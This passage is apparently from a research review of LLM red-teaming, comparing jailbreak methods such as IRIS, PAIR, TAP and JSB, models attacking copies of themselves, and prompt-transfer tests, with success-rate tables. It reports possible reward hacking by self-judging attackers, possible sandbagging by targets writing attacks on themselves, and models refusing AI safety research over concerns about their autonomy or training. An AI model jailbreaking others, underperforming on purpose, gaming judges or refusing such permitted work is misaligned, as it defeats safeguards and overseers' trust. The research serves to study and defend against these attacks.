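IRIS needed fewer queries than TAP or PAIR. Ramesh and colleagues reported an average of 6.7 for IRIS on GPT-4, counting every query to the model, whether it was acting as attacker or target. Mehrotra and colleagues reported averages of 28.8 for TAP and 39.6 for PAIR, even though they counted only queries to the target. A more capable attacker could explain the difference without any self-knowledge, since good prompts need fewer revisions.

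PAIR and TAP are much less effective against recent models. The branching attack in Franco's study was TAP. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) gives the same TAP results and reports that PAIR succeeded on 7.7% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 4.7% against Fable 5. The requests and judges were different from those in the older tests, but the drop is so large that these differences probably don't explain all of it.

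### What the final step adds

If GPT-4's self-knowledge helped it write prompts, the benefit should appear in the revision stage. Ramesh and colleagues tested this stage alone by leaving out the final step and treating the reply that ended the loop as the result. With two runs per request, it succeeded on 68% of requests for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4 Turbo. A single run would have succeeded less often, on about 43% and 32% of requests if all requests had been equally easy.

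On GPT-4, two runs of self-revision did slightly better than PAIR and slightly worse than TAP. The gap between 68% and 74% is only three of the 50 requests, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 made at most eight attempts at the target, so it was an efficient attacker, but a much smaller model with a broader search did about as well.

The final step accounts for the rest. To find out how much it depended on the earlier revisions, Ramesh and colleagues gave it other text in place of the reply from the revision stage. They tried a harmless answer to the same request, a passage on an unrelated subject and a stock refusal. The success rates were:

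| Target | Reply from the revision stage | Harmless answer | Unrelated text | Stock refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 50% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 92% | 80% | 74% | 32% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 86% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 84% | 82% | 60% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Against the April version of GPT-4 Turbo, the final step succeeded on 74% of requests when it started from unrelated text. This nearly matches TAP's rate against the earlier version, although the model had not written or revised any attack prompts. The researchers had written this step in advance and used the same one for every request. Against this target, it was mostly a conventional jailbreak that another attacker could have used just as well.

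On the January version of GPT-4 Turbo, the final step worked 86% of the time on a reply from the revision stage but rarely on other text, so the revisions were essential for this version. Because two versions only a few months apart differed this much, it is risky to treat "GPT-4 Turbo" as a single target.

Another model could supply the revisions, even where they were essential. Both Claude models resisted the revision stage when they attacked themselves, so the Claude rows start from replies to prompts revised by GPT-4 Turbo, a different company's model. Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to 80% of the requests when it started from these replies, and to none with the other three kinds of text. Ramesh and colleagues also found that prompts were less successful when transferred between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. This drop is more relevant to the question of shared weights than the headline rates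 are.

### What the explanation does

When Ramesh and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly to revise a failed prompt, it tended to refuse. Asking for an explanation first prevented this. On their account, then, the "self-explanation" in the paper's title serves to make the attacking model willing to help, which would be unnecessary with an unlocked model. The term might suggest a more ambitious purpose, in which GPT-4 works out why it refused and uses this insight to get past the refusal.

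An explanation could do this without being accurate. The explanations in the published examples are generic, mostly statements that an AI system follows safety guidelines, and an outsider could have written them without any knowledge of GPT-4. The instructions also describe the target only as an AI system, so the attacker has no particular reason to draw on information about itself.

None of the ablations removes the explanation or changes its content. Running the same loop with explanations from GPT-4, explanations from an equally capable model, and deliberately false explanations could test whether the explanation helps. If all three worked equally well, the content of the explanation would not matter. If accurate explanations worked better than false ones, but GPT-4's were no better than the other model's, the insight would be useful but would not depend on GPT-4 having special access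 to its own workings.

### Diagnosis from outside

Later studies show that an attacker can get useful guidance without any explanation from the target. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) extended PAIR from three rounds to fifteen, with Mixtral attacking Llama 2. The extra twelve rounds added only two successes, 11% of the total. After a few refusals, the attacker tended to drift from the original request to avoid being refused again.

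The study's own method guides the search with the target's loss, which measures how unlikely the target is to give a chosen reply. Unlike a plain refusal, the loss shows whether a failed prompt came close. With this method, 37% of the successes came after the third round, compared with 57% against a version of Llama 3 with stronger safeguards. Computing the loss requires more access than an ordinary chat interface provides, but it does not depend on the target's understanding of itself, because the loss comes from running the target on the prompt.

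JSB, the attack in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026), is closer to IRIS because it also diagnoses a failed attempt before the next revision. The study used three separate models as attacker, target and judge. The judge, Jev, receives only the harmful request and the target's reply. It estimates whether the target refused or complied, and how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. JSB turns these estimates into a score and a sentence about the reply's main fault, and passes both to the attacker with one of six ready-made strategies.

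Tan and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker for every attack and allowed ten queries to the target per request. Classifiers not used in the attacks judged the final answers. Across five open models, JSB succeeded on an average of 84% of requests, TAP on 73% and PAIR on 59%. JSB's lead was smaller on some commercial models. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, JSB succeeded on 19% of requests, TAP on 15% and PAIR on 2%. With 40 queries, JSB's rate rose to 31% and TAP's to 25%.

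The researchers also replaced Mixtral with the weaker Vicuna-13B and attacked one of the open models, Qwen2.5-7B, again:

| Attack | Mixtral as attacker | Vicuna-13B as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JSB | 86% | 78% |
| TAP | 76% | 32% |
| PAIR | 57% | 37% |

JSB lost far less than the others, so its guidance seems to make up for some of the attacker's lack of skill. This matters for IRIS because GPT-4 was both a strong attacker and the source of the diagnosis. In JSB, neither attacking nor diagnosing requires the target's weights, and a fairly weak attacker can do well.

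The diagnosis may not fully explain JSB's success. JSB also runs several lines of attack at once, changes strategy when one stalls and restarts from the best attempt so far. Tan and colleagues did not test JSB with these features but without the diagnosis. PAIR and TAP may also have been at a disadvantage, since both used GPT-4o-mini as their judge and Mehrotra and colleagues had found TAP very sensitive to the quality of its judge.

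The two kinds of diagnosis also help at different points. IRIS prompts for an explanation after a refusal, when the attacker needs information about what to change. JSB's judge can identify little about a refusal beyond its type, and the attack usually then switches strategies. The judge gives more detailed feedback once the target has started to answer but the answer is vague or incomplete. An outside judge can therefore replace the target's help in improving a partial answer, but JSB's results do not show whether a copy of the target would explain refusals better.

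## Self-attack rates across model releases

The studies of GPT-4V and GPT-4 tested a few models at one point in time. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether self-attacks were getting easier by running a similar attack on successive models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with each model attacking a copy of itself. Success rates rose with newer models, but these rates depend on how well a model attacks and how willing it is to attack, as well as how well it resists.

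### The attack cycle

The attackers were commercial models with refusal training, which normally decline to write jailbreaks. An experienced red-teamer first persuaded an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help. Kritz and colleagues then reused that conversation, unchanged, to start every attack by every model. In a self-attack, the attacker and target therefore have the same weights and differ only in context.

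Each attack runs in cycles of planning, conversation and debrief. The attacker receives the harmful request and plans an approach. It then converses with the target, which has no access to the planning. In the debrief, GPT-4o judges whether the attack worked, and the attacker uses this judgment to score itself and decide whether it could do better. If the attack failed, the next cycle begins with all earlier cycles still in the attacker's context.

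For the self-attacks, Kritz and colleagues chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Most of these involved cyberattacks, other illegal activity, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each attack ran for up to ten cycles, and the attacking models generated their own strategies. A separate judge model, OpenAI's o3, then classified each attack as a success or failure.

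Conversation length per cycle varied because Kritz and colleagues had found that different attackers did best with different lengths. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could send its target six messages per cycle, Gemini 1.5 Pro three and o3 two. Over ten cycles, that allows 60, 30 and 20 messages. IRIS made far fewer attempts, so its success rates are not comparable with these.

### Why the rates rose

Kritz and colleagues report that self-attack rates increased over 12 months by 28% for Anthropic's models and by 66% for both Google's and OpenAI's. They do not say whether these are percentage-point or relative increases. From a starting rate of 30%, an increase of 66 percentage points would give 96%, while a relative increase of 66% would give about 50%. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were especially vulnerable, and o3 had a much higher rate than earlier OpenAI models such as GPT-4o.

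With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. If the figure for Anthropic is a relative increase, for example from 50% to 64%, chance could explain it. An increase of 66 points would be far too large for chance to explain.

Kritz and colleagues warn that a low self-attack rate can mean either a strong safeguard or a weak attacker. GPT-4o agreed to write jailbreaks but was bad at it, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each broke GPT-4o's safeguards on more than 90% of a larger set of requests. If GPT-4o fails to jailbreak itself, that is therefore weak evidence that its safeguards are strong.

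A rising rate is ambiguous for the same reason, because each new release changes both the attacker and the target. Suppose an old model and a new one had these success rates:

| | Old model as target | New model as target |
|---|---|---|
| Old model as attacker | 20% | 9% |
| New model as attacker | 80% | 60% |

In this invented example, the self-attack rate triples from 20% to 60%, even though both attackers succeed less often against the new model. The new model has better safeguards, but its ability to attack has improved even more.

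Better attackers probably explain part of the real increase. When Kritz and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the target, reasoning models improved faster from cycle to cycle than other attackers. Testing whether safeguards also got weaker would require a full set of pairings between old and new models, like the one in the table.

The increase matters for security whatever its cause, because anyone who can use a model can also try to use it as an attacker. Scale AI, where Kritz and colleagues did the work, pointed out that an adversary could focus on getting a model to agree to write jailbreaks, then leave the individual harmful requests to that model. The company kept the prompts private to prevent misuse.

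### Willingness to attack

After persuading one version of Claude, Kritz and colleagues tried the same conversation on twelve other models. Ten agreed to attack and could write at least some jailbreaks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed quickly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku needed much more persuasion.

The two exceptions failed for different reasons. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually refused to attack, and when it did agree, it often went back to refusing a few messages later. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed that it refused because it mistakenly thought the user wanted it to carry out the harmful request itself.

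Other models agreed and later withdrew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this most often, usually while planning its first attack, though the researchers could generally get it to continue. o3 tended to withdraw after the target had replied, when the attack was already over.

Refusals also complicate the trend for Anthropic's models. Kritz and colleagues say they measured self-attack rates only for models that could serve as attackers. If so, they left out the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the trend may rest on just two Claude models released four months apart. If they did include it, its refusals would have lowered the starting rate, and some of the increase would reflect a greater willingness to attack.

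*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents in simulated workplaces, such as a telecom company or a software team. Some attacks asked the agent directly to do something harmful, while others used prompt injection. An attack counted as successful only if the simulated systems showed that the harm had been done, for example that a fraudulent refund had gone through.

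The same model served as target, critic and attacker throughout. In one setup, the target explained why an attack had failed, and a separate copy wrote the next one. In another, the target wrote the next attack itself, continuing the conversation in which it had just resisted. The success rates were:

| Model and agent software | Type of attack | Separate copy writes the next attack | Target writes the next attack |
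|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | Direct | 43.5% | 38.1% |
| | Prompt injection | 43.0% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| | Prompt injection | 66.1% | 44.1% |
| GPT-5.1, OpenClaw | Direct | 86.2% | 56.7% |
| | Prompt injection | 61.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI Agents SDK | Direct | 63.0% | 59.3% |
| | Prompt injection | 42.8% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | Direct | 64.7% | 62.3% |
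| | Prompt injection | 52.6% | 42.0% |

Across the tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 refused on 13.9% of tasks when a separate copy of the model wrote the next attack and on 47.8% when the target wrote it. The weights were the same in both cases, so the refusal rate depended heavily on context. It also depended on the software that connected the model to its tools. When GPT-5.1 had to write attacks on itself in the target's conversation, it refused on 84% of tasks in OpenClaw but on only 3.6% in the OpenAI Agents SDK. The attacks in OpenClaw still succeeded on 43% to 57% of tasks, so one refusal did not always end an attack.

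Refusals do not fully explain why the target was a worse attacker. GPT-5.1 rarely refused in the OpenAI Agents SDK, yet its success rate on direct attacks was 25 percentage points lower when the target wrote them. Kang and colleagues found that the model could diagnose a failure and then write an attack that made little use of the diagnosis. They describe this as consistent with sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but do not claim to know the model's motive. Alternatively, a long conversation about resisting an attack might be a poor starting point for writing one.

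On direct attacks, the gap between the two setups was two to four points for GPT-5.5, compared with 25 to 30 for GPT-5.1. This may mean that GPT-5.5 is more willing to attack itself, although Kang and colleagues tested it on a selected subset of the tasks. They do not report how many attempts each attack allowed or give margins of error. Their detailed tables also repeat figures for direct attacks in two workplaces, probably by mistake, so small differences may not mean much.

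System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, do not seem to measure whether a model will red-team a copy of itself. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run related tests of whether models will help with AI safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused, objecting, for example, to research that would reduce models' autonomy or contribute directly to their own training. In a later round of tests, reported in UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

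Those tasks included producing training data and choosing monitoring systems, which are less openly adversarial than writing jailbreaks, so a model that helps with them might still refuse to attack itself. In some of the institute's scenarios, the model being studied had the same name as the model doing the work, and in others it was a different model. Making the same comparison with red-teaming tasks could show whether models are more reluctant to attack themselves than to attack others.

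### What attackers know before feedback

If an attacker has inside knowledge of its target, that knowledge should show in its first attempts. Kritz and colleagues tracked the success of six attackers against GPT-4o in each cycle and report that none produced a useful attack in the first. The attackers succeeded only after they could review earlier failures.

General knowledge of how chatbots behave was evidently not enough for the attackers to succeed in the first cycle, even though each could send between two and six messages and adjust to the target's replies. If an attacker really failed on all 200 requests in this test, its true success rate in that cycle was probably below 1.5%.

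None of the six attackers was GPT-4o, so the result gives no direct evidence about self-knowledge, but it does provide a baseline for testing it. The six started with a success rate of about zero. If GPT-4o were as capable as they were and no more likely to refuse, success against itself in the first cycle would suggest that it had information they lacked. GPT-4o was too poor an attacker for this test, but the same comparison would work with a more capable model.

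Attackers may also have failed in the first cycle for reasons other than a lack of knowledge, since some were still withdrawing their cooperation then. An earlier version of the paper makes the weaker claim that attackers fail in the first cycle "in most cases". Single attempts can work in other settings. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, one-shot persuasion without feedback succeeded 3% of the time against Opus 4.8.

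The self-attack rates in *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* come from up to ten cycles, so they mostly reflect how well each model learned from failure. A model with no inside knowledge of its own safeguards could still score highly. Researchers looking for evidence of such knowledge would need the self-attack rate for each cycle, especially the first.

Kang and colleagues compared two sources of feedback on failed attacks. Either the target explained the failure in the conversation where it happened, or a separate copy with the same weights explained it from a record of the attempt. In both cases, another copy wrote the next attack. The overall success rate was 63.2% with the target's explanations and 57.3% with the separate copy's.

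The target's advantage came at least partly from its reasoning during the attack. When Kang and colleagues removed this reasoning from its context, later attacks succeeded less often:

| Model | Type of attack | With the reasoning | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Direct | 42% | 25% |
| | Prompt injection | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | Direct | 71% | 65% |
| | Prompt injection | 82% | 67% |

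An attacker with different weights could also benefit from this reasoning if it could ask the target to explain itself in the same conversation. Kang and colleagues did not test an unrelated attacker this way, so they cannot say whether a copy makes better use of the explanation. Their results show that sharing the target's context helps an attacker, but not whether sharing its weights does.

### When attackers judge themselves

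In early runs, Kritz and colleagues let the attacker decide whether it had succeeded. When they checked its verdicts by hand, they found many false positives, which were answers that looked alarming but contained nothing harmful, such as fictional instructions. They suggest these could be honest mistakes or reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task.

They therefore used GPT-4o to judge each cycle. For the final results they used o3, because it agreed better with human judgements. They also instructed o3 to give the lowest score if an attacker had inserted a fake judge's comment into the conversation, which they thought might happen in rare cases.

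These judges ran in separate conversations, but sometimes used the same model as the attacker. When o3 attacked itself, it was also the final judge, so any tendency to misjudge its own writing could have affected its self-attack rate.

The attacker's own scores could still affect the results, because an attack ended early if the attacker gave itself full marks and saw no room for improvement. An overconfident attacker could mistake a failure for a success and stop, and o3 would later mark the attempt as failed. Self-judging inflates the success rate if researchers accept the attacker's verdict as the result, but can lower it if the verdict only decides when to stop. TAP had the same problem with early stopping when it used a weaker judge.

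Self-attack rates may also be rising because newer models are better at detecting when an attack has failed, and so make fuller use of their ten cycles.

### Unlocked and helpful-only attackers

Persuading a model to attack is unreliable, so many researchers use attackers that have no refusals to overcome. Kritz and colleagues chose not to, partly because the most capable models were available only through their developers' interfaces, which made them hard to modify. They note that further training can easily remove the safeguards of open models. But further training does not always turn a refusal-trained model into a good attacker. In *Jailbreak Mimicry*, Ntais (2025) failed to train a safety-trained version of Llama 3 to write jailbreaks and instead used a base model, which had no safety training.

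An attacker modified to remove its refusals is no longer quite the same model as the target, although it may keep most of the same knowledge and writing style. If self-attacks work because the attacker shares these with the target, the modified attacker should do about as well as an exact copy. But if their success depends on predicting when the target will refuse, the modification may have removed the information needed to do so.

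How much is lost probably depends on why the attacker doesn't refuse. An unlocked model may keep some of what it learned from refusal training. For example, the earlier findings about refusal and harmfulness suggest that it may still recognise harm after its refusal signal is removed. A helpful-only model has had no chance to learn which requests the target will decline, though the two may otherwise be nearly identical.

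Either kind of attacker could also wrongly predict how the target will respond. If a model predicts refusals by working out how it would respond itself, an attacker that never refuses will expect the target to comply too. An attacker that was persuaded to take part might make the same mistake, because its context has made it more willing than the target to help with harmful requests, even though the two have the same weights.

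Researchers could test this before running any attacks. They could ask the target, an unlocked version and a helpful-only version to predict the target's responses to borderline requests, as Gondil tested models' predictions of their own refusals. Each model should make its predictions in the context it would have as an attacker. If the unlocked version predicted the target's refusals as well as the target did, it would be a reasonable substitute in a self-attack. If it did worse, its low success rate as an attacker would not show that an exact copy lacks an advantage.

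## Whether a prompt works best on the model that wrote it

Researchers can also look for a self-attack advantage with transfer tests, in which they send a finished prompt, unchanged, to a different model. If a model knew something about its own safeguards that other models didn't, its prompts should work better on copies of itself than on other models. But feedback from the target can produce the same pattern, and so can the way researchers choose which prompts to test.

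### The IRIS transfer results

Ramesh and colleagues ran a transfer test with IRIS, in which a model revises a prompt until its own copy stops refusing. They took the last prompt that GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo had written for each of 50 requests and sent it to another model. That model then carried out IRIS's final step, making its own reply more harmful. The success rates were:

| Target | Prompts by GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts by GPT-4 |
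|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 72% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92% | 94% |

GPT-4 Turbo's prompts did 16 percentage points worse on GPT-4 than on GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4's prompts did 20 points worse on GPT-4 Turbo than on GPT-4. The average drop is 18 points. Averaging the two directions largely cancels out any general difference between the models in how well they write prompts or how easy they are to jailbreak.

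The difference is 9 of the 50 requests. Treating the four rates as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the true difference is probably between 9 and 27 points. On the log-odds scale used earlier for the self-attack advantage, the difference corresponds to multiplying the odds of success by about seven, but that figure would be five if GPT-4 had failed on one more request against itself.

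The Claude results help check whether one set of prompts was simply stronger. GPT-4 Turbo's prompts succeeded on four more requests than the other set on Opus and one fewer on Sonnet, differences that could easily be chance. There are no success rates for prompts the Claude models wrote for themselves, because both models resisted the revision stage.

GPT-4 Turbo's prompts worked as well on Sonnet as on GPT-4 Turbo. But the final step usually worked on Sonnet even when it started from unrelated text.

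The final step also obscures the comparison between the two GPT models. GPT-4's prompts succeeded on GPT-4 Turbo 78% of the time, but the final step alone succeeded 80% of the time when it started from a harmless answer. The transferred prompts may therefore have done little more than avoid a refusal. Because the final step can succeed even when the prompt is weak, the difference between the two models' prompts could be larger than 18 points. Scoring the replies before that step would measure the prompts' effect more directly.

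### How selection creates a difference

IRIS's final step used the reply that had ended the revisions, so the model that wrote the prompt never had to answer it twice. The other model had to answer it afresh, and nobody had checked in advance that it would. This difference alone could make a prompt seem to work better on the model that wrote it.

For example, suppose an outsider who knows nothing about models A and B drafts 100 prompts. Twenty work on both models, ten only on A, ten only on B, and sixty on neither. If the outsider tests them all on A and keeps the 30 that work, the kept prompts have a success rate of 100% on A and 67% on B. Selecting on B would reverse these rates. The kept prompts seem tailored to whichever model the outsider used to select them, even though the original drafts are the same.

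Mehrotra and colleagues found this pattern in tests with the same 50 requests. Their attacker, Vicuna-13B, was a different model from the two targets, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. With TAP, 24 of the 42 prompts that worked on GPT-4 Turbo also worked on GPT-4, and 29 of 45 worked in the other direction. With PAIR, the figures were 18 of 22 and 19 of 30. Across both directions, 61% of TAP's successful prompts transferred and 71% of PAIR's did. The equivalent figure for IRIS is between 76% and 81%, depending on how many transfers came from prompts that had failed on the model that wrote them.

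So an outside attacker's prompts lost at least as much effectiveness in transfer as those from the self-attacks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different test conditions and only IRIS had a final step that could turn failed attempts into successes. Still, the drop in the IRIS results can be explained without self-knowledge.

Selected prompts may not keep working even on the model they first worked on. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, collected prompt injections that people wrote in a public competition. They reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, including each attack's original target. Many attacks did not work reliably on their original targets, though attacks on Claude and GPT models succeeded again at least half the time.

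A model's replies to a single prompt can vary widely. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collected ten replies to each prompt from each model they tested. For nearly one in five prompts, the ten replies ranged from the lowest possible harmfulness score to the highest. If replies to IRIS's prompts varied as much, rerunning the prompts on the models that wrote them could shrink or eliminate the 18-point difference.

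### Tailoring through feedback

Some prompts probably do suit a particular target, but an attacker can learn to tailor them from the target's replies. In *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI study, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained one attacker against nine defender models with fixed weights. They then took the attacks it had found against each defender and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well. They concluded that the attacker had learned to probe each defender and tailor its attacks to that model's weaknesses.

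The attacker could share weights with at most one of the nine models, so shared weights cannot explain its specialised attacks on most of them. But it had plenty of feedback, since it could query the defender before submitting an attack. In GPT-Red's training, it sometimes also saw the defender's full response and the probability the defender gave each token.

Selection could also explain part of this result, because each attack had already beaten one defender before the researchers tried it on the others. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) is less open to this objection because it transferred trained attackers, which hold new conversations with each target, instead of finished prompts. Attackers trained against a single model did well on that model, but their success on other families depended heavily on which model they had trained against. Attackers trained against several models generalized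 better. Feedback had evidently changed the attackers themselves, in addition to selecting among their prompts.

### Which models a prompt transfers to

Prompts transfer more reliably between models that process text in similar ways. Angell and colleagues tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 prompts, and compared the results across all 380 ordered pairs of models.

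To measure similarity, the researchers gave every model 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that produced the most similar internal activity in that model, and linked the prompt to each of them. The similarity of two models is the number of links found in both, divided by the number found in at least one. Exact copies would score 1, but different models rarely scored above 0.5.

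Angell and colleagues then tested how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another at least once in ten tries. The prediction was never poor between very similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for good transfer but not necessary. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

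They also tested whether increasing similarity would increase transfer. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model, the imitator, to copy the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in examples of the imitator's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In the pair with the largest change, a Qwen model imitating a Gemma model, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it had imitated. This held for both the fixed set of prompts and new ones they optimised against the imitator.

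The experiment covers only three pairs, and Angell and colleagues compared each imitator with its own earlier version. Training another version on a third model's answers would show how much of the improvement came from imitating the right model.

These results suggest that the best stand-in for a target model is a copy of it, because a prompt that works on one should work about as often on the other. They don't show that a copy would also write the best prompts, since none of the models in the study wrote the prompts. An outsider can also get part of the benefit of a copy by training another model to imitate the target's harmless answers, without sending the target any suspicious requests.

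Transfer also depends on the type of jailbreak. A later version of the study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, reports that prompts asking a model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than prompts written in a cipher. IRIS's prompts are in ordinary language, so they should transfer well whichever model wrote them.

Attacks that bypass text behave differently. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) describes attacks that directly alter a language model's internal activity. They jailbroke the model they were built for but failed on others. Sharing the target's weights would help with such an attack, but a model attacking itself can't carry it out if it can only send text.

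Similarity between two models cannot fully explain transfer, because it is symmetric, while prompts often transfer better in one direction than the other. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised 10,000 short nonsense strings against each of four models. Strings optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's did to Llama, which was the harder of the two to break. The strings that transferred best were mainly those that pushed a model's internal activity furthest from its refusal direction.

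Ordinary-language prompts show the same asymmetry. When Chao and colleagues used Mixtral as the attacker, prompts developed against GPT-4 worked on the weaker Vicuna 71% of the time, but those developed against Vicuna worked on GPT-4 only 27% of the time. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Participants could adapt successful attacks to other models, which may have made transfer look easier than it is.

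A prompt can work better on a new target than on the model used to develop it. *SoK* (2026) found this on average for several attack methods, including PAIR, and suggests that the original models were probably more capable or more cautious than the new ones. Comparing the model that wrote a prompt with only one other model can therefore be misleading in either direction, depending on which of the two is easier to break.

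### A crossed design

In IRIS, the model that wrote a prompt was always the model that supplied the feedback, so the results cannot separate the two influences. The table shows invented success rates on a target A under two opposite assumptions:

| Author | Source of feedback | If only feedback matters | If only authorship matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 80% | 80% |
| A | B | 60% | 80% |
| B | A | 80% | 60% |
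| B | B | 60% | 60% |

IRIS tested only the combinations in the first and last rows, where the two assumptions predict the same results. Testing the middle rows, where each model writes prompts using the other's replies, would distinguish between the assumptions.

A full version of the test would use several authors, including some unrelated to any target. Each author would develop prompts with the same amount of feedback from each target in turn, and researchers would then try every prompt on every target. For prompts by author *a*, developed with feedback from model *d* and tried on target *t*, the earlier formula for the self-attack advantage becomes

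logit(success rate) = strength of *a* + effect of developing on *d* + weakness of *t* + *f* if *d* = *t* + *g* if *a* = *t*

*f* is the benefit of feedback from the right target, and *g* is the self-attack advantage, as before. The model includes an effect of developing on *d* because prompts developed on harder models have been found to transfer better. The IRIS difference combines *f*, *g* and the effect of selection. An extra term for cases where *a* = *d* could show whether a model learns more from a copy's refusals than from another model's. Learning more from a copy's would be a form of self-knowledge.

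To remove the effect of selection, researchers would have every author write a fixed number of drafts and submit the last one, whether or not any had worked. They would then run the submitted prompts again on all the targets, including the one that supplied the feedback. They could also test the first drafts, which were written before any feedback, so *f* does not apply.

The test would need more than 50 requests. With 50 requests for each rate, the difference between two independent success rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take nearly 800 requests for each rate, although using the same requests throughout and averaging over several models would lower that number.

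A version with three models writing prompts, three sources of feedback and three targets would still be feasible. With 100 requests, it would produce 900 final prompts, and running each one ten times on every target would take 27,000 runs. Dziemian and colleagues made about 39,000 runs in their transfer test, and Angell and colleagues collected about two million replies.

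## Same-model and cross-model attacks compared

In a transfer test, researchers try a finished prompt on a second model. They can also run complete attacks, with feedback, between many attackers and many targets. If some models serve as both attacker and target, the results can show how well each one attacks itself, how well it attacks others, and how well others attack it. Researchers need all three measurements to estimate the self-attack advantage.

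### The capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested 22 attackers on 29 targets to learn what happens to red-teaming when the target is more capable than the attacker. All the attackers were unlocked, so reluctance to write jailbreaks should not have affected the results much. The tests used four attack methods and 50 requests from HarmBench, with up to 25 tries per request.

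More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell once the target was the more capable of the two. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and fitted a line for each target:

logit(ASR) = *k* × gap + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much the target's resistance depends on the attacker's capability. The intercept *b* measures how vulnerable the target is to an attacker with the same benchmark score.

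An attacker is one logit ahead if, for example, it scores 73% on the benchmark and the target scores 50%. The study's first version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), has a median fit with a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of 0.79. With no gap, the log-odds of success are 0.79, which means odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a success rate of 69%. The same calculation gives the other rates:

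| Attacker compared with target | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| Two logits behind | 6% |
| One logit behind | 28% |
| Equal | 69% |
| One logit ahead | 93% |

An attacker can often succeed even when it is somewhat less capable than its target. For example, an attacker that scores 60% on the benchmark would succeed on about half the requests against a target that scores 70%.

The February 2026 revision gives higher success rates for equal models. When a few unusually robust targets are excluded, the median intercept is 1.23, which corresponds to a success rate of 77%.

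A self-attack rate of 70% or 80% is therefore no evidence of self-knowledge, because an unrelated attacker of equal capability should do about as well. Separating self-knowledge from capability is especially hard when the target is the most capable model available, because every other attacker is weaker. Suppose the best model scores 90% on the benchmark and the best outside attacker scores 77%, one logit less. The median fit predicts that the outside attacker will succeed on 28% of requests and the model attacking itself on 69%. A researcher who compared only those two rates could attribute the 41-point difference to shared weights, although the formula contains no term for them.

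This may also help explain low success rates against recent models. Franco's attackers were probably less capable than the Anthropic models they attacked, so a copy of the target might do better even without special knowledge of itself. The curve doesn't show how much better, because it comes from older models and from attackers without special training, and some trained attackers beat more capable targets.

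### Robust targets and the choice of judge

Several early Llama models were exceptions to the general pattern, as they were much harder to jailbreak than their benchmark scores would suggest. PAIR had also had limited success against Llama 2. Capability alone evidently does not determine how robust a model is, and differences in refusal training are a likely reason for these exceptions.

If one of these Llama models attacked itself, the gap would be zero but the success rate would probably be far below 69%. Compared with the median curve, the model would seem unusually bad at attacking itself, when it is a hard target for every attacker. A fair comparison has to use the line fitted to that target.

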